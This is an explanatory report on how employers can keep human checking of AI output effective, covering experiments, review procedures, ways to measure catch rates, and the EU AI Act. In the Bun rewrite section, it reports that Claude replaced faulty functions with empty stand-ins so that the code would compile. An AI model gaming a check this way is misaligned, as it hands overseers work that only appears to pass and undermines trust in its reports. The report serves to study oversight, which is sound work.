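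An appendix to the paper appears to contradict its main result. In the appendix, after adjustment for the task and differences between participants, the share of correct judgements is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The main text ranks the groups in the reverse order. The two analyses also differ on whether people did better on the drafts with errors or on those without.

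Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis had counted incorrect judgements as correct. The assumptions group's adjusted score would then be 67% and the control group's 48%. But Ghosh and colleagues do not report such a mix-up, and they describe the two analyses as consistent. In both, the difference between the assumptions group and the control group could be due to chance once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons. An employer would be unwise to choose a tool based on this experiment.

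### Showing the evidence before the answer

VArify (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is an experimental tool for food scientists that combines a forcing function with access to evidence. It is built on a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, which other software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. When a user asks a question, VArify first shows a summary of the evidence it has retrieved and a diagram of the links. The answer appears only after she ticks a box confirming that she has reviewed both. She can then click from a food in the answer to its place in the diagram, and from there to a sentence in the original paper.

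Seeing the source sentence helped one food scientist trace a surprising claim in a database that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound from turmeric. The sentence described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries, but the database listed it as a natural ingredient. With only a link to the paper, the scientist would have had to search for the sentence.

Only six people took part in this study, and Lee, Lam and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. One participant found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick. The summary might also mislead people, because an AI model writes it and can leave out or distort some of the evidence.

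Visual evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Lee, Lam and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues, who found that even experts in this kind of database could overtrust wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Lee, Lam and colleagues saw something similar in their own preliminary study, in which five people used a chatbot with tables of evidence. Participants read the answer first and looked in the tables for entries that matched it. Some accepted the answer after checking only a few rows. They also wrongly took the order of the rows as a sign of relevance.

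Even a careful user of such a tool can miss an omission. If the software doesn't retrieve a fact and the user doesn't already know it, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

### Features that expose irrelevant answers

Some of these features can also show that a tool has answered the wrong question. The simplest is a restatement of the request. When the manager at the furniture company asks how chairs did last quarter, the tool could first say that it will compare unit sales of office chairs from July to September with those of the previous quarter. If she meant revenue from all seating, she can correct it before reading any figures. This takes her a few seconds. A list of sources for the sales figures would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

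VArify has a similar feature, which shows how the software interpreted the terms in a question. One user asked about heart disease and got few results because the software had searched for pulmonary heart disease, a narrower condition. The user could see this, choose the broader term and run the search again. The evidence for the first answer could have been accurate but about the wrong disease.

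A list of assumptions can expose mismatches that a restatement leaves out. One person whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed noticed that the AI's plan relied on information the task did not provide. Another saw that it favoured one group's point of view, although the instructions did not ask for that. Dates on source links can help too. If the summary of the travel policy had linked to a document with last year's date, the personnel officer would have had a reason to look for a newer one.

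No experiment described here measured how many irrelevant answers these features help people catch. Ghosh and colleagues included one plan with irrelevant steps but did not design their study to compare types of error. The features also depend on the model identifying its own assumptions. For example, a tool's plan for entering the Danish market could list the assumption that the company has a distributor there, and the product manager would probably notice if that was wrong. If the model did not account for distribution, the assumption would not be on the list.

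## Which working practices keep human checking effective?

Telling people whether the AI was right has the best experimental support of these practices. Teaching them how a tool typically fails has weaker support, and nobody appears to have tested whether regular work without AI keeps employees good at checking. Nobody appears to have tested a complete checking procedure either, so the one below is based on findings about its parts and on arithmetic.

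### A procedure for employers

An employer can start by listing the tasks that staff do with AI and sorting them by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. Rough estimates will do. At the furniture company, a wrong date in an internal meeting note takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, so nobody needs to review the notes. An error in an AI-drafted report on whether to open a sales office in Denmark could lead the company to waste €100,000. If one such report in ten contains an error that serious, and a check finds 70% of these errors, checking saves an average of €7,000 per report and is worth several hours of work.

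If the company doesn't know how often the tool errs at a task, it can check the first 30 outputs thoroughly. Even if it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, which may be good enough for product descriptions but not for supplier contracts.

A manager has to decide who checks what, and against which source. An instruction to "review the report" specifies neither. The checker also needs enough time. If a check takes four hours and the schedule allows only one, the employer has to either commission fewer reports or leave part of each one unchecked and tell readers so.

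Checkers record what they compared with what, which errors they found, how long it took and which AI model wrote the draft, because a signature alone doesn't show what was checked. The record also includes errors that colleagues or customers discover later, since these show what the checks missed. The company can then drop checks that seldom find anything important and add checks for errors that keep getting through. When it switches to a new model or gives the tool a new kind of task, the old record is a poor guide, and staff should check thoroughly again for a while.

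*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a university course in which students check more of the output when errors are more likely. They check every citation that a general chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the data that a specialised tool extracts from papers. The principle is sensible, but a 25% sample is much better at revealing common errors than rare ones. If two of 40 extracted figures are wrong, a random check of ten will miss both about 56% of the time. It is safer to check every figure that the decision depends on and sample the rest.

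### Checking a market report

Suppose an AI tool drafts a report on the Danish office-chair market, with 40 figures and 25 citations. A product manager will use it to decide whether to open a sales office. The company could divide the work like this.

| Check | Who does it | What they compare | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the request | Product manager | The draft with a list of what he needs to know | 15 minutes |
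| Citations | Junior analyst | Each cited claim with the passage in the source | 2 hours |
| Figures | Senior analyst | The 12 figures that matter most, and 7 of the other 28, with the original tables | 1 hour |
| Reasoning | Logistics manager | The conclusions with the evidence and her own knowledge | 45 minutes |

The product manager checks the draft first, in case it answers the wrong question. He should list the questions he wants answered before he opens it. If the list includes "Who would distribute our chairs?", he will notice that the draft doesn't mention distributors.

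The junior analyst has to open each source and find the relevant passage, because a real article may not support the claim, as happened with one in Deloitte's Australian report. If a source is behind a paywall, she records the claim as unverified. The senior analyst checks the year, unit and category against the source, as well as the digits. If the draft labels a figure in Danish kroner as euros, the amount is about seven and a half times too large, even though every digit matches the source.

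The logistics manager looks for conclusions that don't follow from correct facts. The draft might forecast sales of €1.5 million, which is 5% of a €30 million market. The multiplication is right, and 5% may well be the company's share at home, but the company took 20 years to build that share. Someone who checked only the figures would approve the forecast.

The product manager then receives the report and the record, which might show that the analyst verified 23 of the 25 citations and could not open the other two. If one of those two supports the market size figure, he can ask for another source before he decides.

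### Training and feedback

The doctors in Pakistan who were misled by altered AI suggestions had all taken an AI course, so training doesn't always prevent such errors, though it may still help. In another trial, reported by the Pakistani university LUMS, 58 doctors with 20 hours of training scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. All the doctors in both trials had been trained, so neither trial shows what difference the training made.

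*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Twenty people said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting where the model would fail.

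The study had no group that repeated the questions without training, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The effect of training also varied by subject. On elementary mathematics, people's accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people had applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit.

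An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in the answers they gave with the model's help. The two results are compatible because a person can know the tool is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. An employee in that position needs a colleague or source to consult, as well as training.

As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach employees. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had learned to recognise GPT-4o's weakness would still have had no warning of nearly nine-tenths of its errors. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that training should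 be short and that employers should update it from their own records when the model changes.

Surveys after a course are poor evidence that it worked. Gogovi's students felt much more confident about detecting hallucinations by the end, but the survey did not test whether they detected more of them.

The evidence for feedback is stronger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The chatbot consistently argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

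| Jones and colleagues | Followed a chatbot with a good record | Followed a chatbot with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign of noticing that one chatbot was always wrong. Few office workers get quick feedback, and a wrong market forecast may go undetected for a year. A company can shorten the delay by telling checkers about every error found later. Pay and feedback together also helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, but the effect of pay alone is unclear.

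### A view of one's own and a second reviewer

Everyone in the experiment by Jones and colleagues committed to an answer before talking to the chatbot, yet it still persuaded many of them to accept a wrong one. The questions were hard, and a separate group of 90 students got only 47% of them right when choosing between two options. Forming a view first is therefore weak protection when that view is little better than a guess. Only among participants who had been very confident in their own answer was the chatbot more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. Experiments with software that makes people decide first have also had mixed results.

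At work, forming a view first can mean making a rough five-minute estimate. Before opening the draft, the senior analyst might reason that three million people work in Denmark and half of them need an office chair. If a chair lasts ten years, that makes 150,000 chairs a year, or €30 million at €200 each. If the draft then gives a market size of €310 million, she knows to look for a mistake in one of the two figures. A draft figure of €35 million could still be wrong, because a rough estimate reveals only large errors.

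Two reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, and each may take less care because of the other. If each finds 70% of errors, together they would find 91% if their misses were unrelated, but they are likely to find fewer. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a secondary review also failed to catch the invented citations.

Most research on second reviewers comes from software, where programmers routinely inspect each other's code. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the practice to formal inspections in the 1970s, in which small trained teams met to go through code with checklists. Michael Fagan reported in 1976 that inspections could find most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. Votta later found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone for the meeting, and another study found no significant difference in defect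 detection between inspections with and without meetings.

These findings suggest that two reviewers should read the draft separately and share their comments only after both have finished. AI assistance may not replace a second reviewer, since Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. All of this evidence concerns code, and there appears to be no experiment comparing one reviewer with two on AI-written business documents. A second reviewer costs about as much as the first and finds fewer new errors, so it makes sense to use one only for high-stakes documents.

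### Regular work without AI

Some employers may want staff to do part of their work without AI so that they keep their skills. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether employees who regularly work without AI find more errors than colleagues who don't. The studies of doctors have had mixed results on whether experienced people lose skill at all after using AI. There is also no evidence on whether one day a week without AI would be too little or too much.

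The drawback is easier to see, because work usually takes longer without AI. Working unaided is probably most worthwhile for beginners, who tend to learn less when AI does a task for them, and for the few people who check the most important documents. The furniture company could have each analyst write one market report in ten without AI. If half of the analysts started six months before the others, the company could compare how many planted errors the two groups find and learn whether the practice is worth the extra time.

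### How to measure checking

A colleague plants 20 errors in a copy of an AI-written report, keeps a list of them and gives the copy to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds 14, her catch rate is 70%. With so few errors, chance strongly affects the result, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. If she found 70 out of 100, it would run from about 60% to 78%.

Suppose she also finds 35 errors that the AI made. If she catches these at the same rate as planted ones, the draft contained about 50 (35 ÷ 0.7), and she missed about 15. Using the ends of the interval instead of 0.7, the number missed could be anywhere from 6 to 38. This estimate is imprecise, but even 6 missed errors would be a good reason to check the draft again.

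The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of figures that broke the rules. Suppose the colleague plants wrong digits, but the real errors are figures that break the rules. If the reviewer does as well as those participants, she will appear to have missed about 8 real errors when she has missed about 78. The colleague should therefore model the planted errors on real ones from the company's record, and delete some necessary information as well as change figures.

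Planting one or two errors in each of many reports is more realistic than planting 20 in one report. The company should also count how many correct statements the reviewer marks as wrong, because a reviewer who marks everything as wrong would catch every error.

The report people use must not contain planted errors. The simplest way to ensure this is to plant them only in a copy, then transfer the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the original.

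Another method needs two reviewers and no planted errors. Suppose one finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 16 of the second one's 20, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 30. In general,

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*,

where *N* is the total number of errors, *a* and *b* are the numbers that each reviewer found, and *m* is the number that both found. Here, 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together the reviewers found 28 different errors, so about two remain.

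The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the report contained ten more errors that neither reviewer knew enough to recognise, the true total would be 40, but the formula would still give 30. The estimate is also too low if one reviewer sees the other's list, because that increases the overlap. If one concentrates on figures and the other on citations, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Each reviewer therefore has to check the whole report separately.

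### Output too large to read

AI can produce more in a day than a person can read in a month, but software can do some of the checking. Programmers check large programs with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on cases with known results. For other work, software can recalculate every total from the original data, confirm that each quotation appears word for word in its source and flag links that don't open.

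In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the rules, if someone writes the proof in a formal language. It can't check whether the theorem is the one the user needed. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

A second AI model can also read everything, but it may make the same errors as the first. Suppose 2% of the entries in a product database are wrong. If a second model finds 90% of the errors, only 0.2% of entries stay wrong. But if half of the errors have a cause that both models share, the second model finds none of those and 90% of the rest, so 1.1% of entries stay wrong.

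The material given to a second model also affects how well it checks the work. Liu and Gao found that AI code reviewers disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. Checklists can also make a model less accurate. In a small preliminary test, one model correctly judged 10 of 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, but only five or six when it had to work through a checklist of points from an analysis tool, because it declared more functions safe after completing the list. It therefore seems wise to give a second model the work and the original sources, without the first model's reasons for thinking the work is right.

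*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how to check AI output on this scale. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript software. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate about 535,000 lines of it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The job took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and added more than a million lines.

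The main check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a third language, so it could test the old and new versions in the same way. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner accepted the new version only when it passed the whole suite on all six platforms. He did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were actually running.

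At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the changed code without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume it was wrong. They found serious faults, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. But Claude had also written the code, so the reviewers could have shared its blind spots. Sumner himself read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

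AI can also satisfy an automated check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a runnable program, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary instruction sat inside a kind of safety check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the developers' test version worked but the finished product lacked the instruction. Since accepting the code, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It also continuously runs software that feeds unusual input to parts of Bun, which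 has led to about 15 proposed fixes that people review.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. Willison (2026) found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running the new version. That supports the claim that people use the new version, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

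Bun was unusually easy to check because the old program defined the right result. The report on Denmark has no earlier correct version to compare it with. Software can check its sums, quotations and links, which leaves people more time to check its reasoning and whether it answers the request.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. It covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's rules and dates on 27 July 2026.

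| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, in its current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to suitable people | The same dates as Article 14 |

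Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under the amended article, organisations must take measures to support AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and how they will use the system. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An employer could therefore comply without knowing whether its training helps anyone find errors.

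Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. It takes effect in 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and in 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

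The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

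At the furniture company, drafting a market report is not a high-risk use, so only Article 4 would apply. A tool that ranks job applicants would also come under Articles 14 and 26. It is less clear how to prove that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but testing whether employees catch planted errors would be more informative than a record that they attended training.

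### Does a named reviewer only absorb blame?

One objection to these practices is that the human reviewer is there mainly to take the blame. Suppose an employee has to approve 60 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day, and a proper check of each takes 20 minutes. She has time to check 24. If she signs all 60, she signs at least 36 without a proper check, and her signature may lead other people to trust them. If one of those letters turns out to be wrong, her name is on it, although her manager set the workload.

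The objection is right about arrangements like this, which are probably common. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert, Walter, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines a related problem in the law, which divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Making reviewers aware of the bias does not give them more time or better tools.

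But removing the reviewer's name wouldn't get the letters checked, because each person who handles a letter could then assume that someone else had read it. Responsibility also doesn't have to fall on the most junior person. In the Delaware case, it fell on the lawyer who had signed the brief.

To check AI drafts effectively, a reviewer needs enough time, access to the sources, knowledge of the subject and the authority to reject a draft. She must also be able to mark a letter as unchecked without getting into trouble. It is fair to hold her responsible if she has 20 minutes per letter and still skips the check, but if she has only eight, the person who set the schedule should answer for the errors. The record of how long checks take will show that eight minutes was too short.

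Planted errors can also show when a review isn't working. If reviewers find only two of 20, the employer can no longer plausibly blame the next mistake on one careless employee. But managers could also use the test as another way to blame staff, particularly if they rank people by small differences. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 errors may be no better than a colleague who finds 11, because a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.
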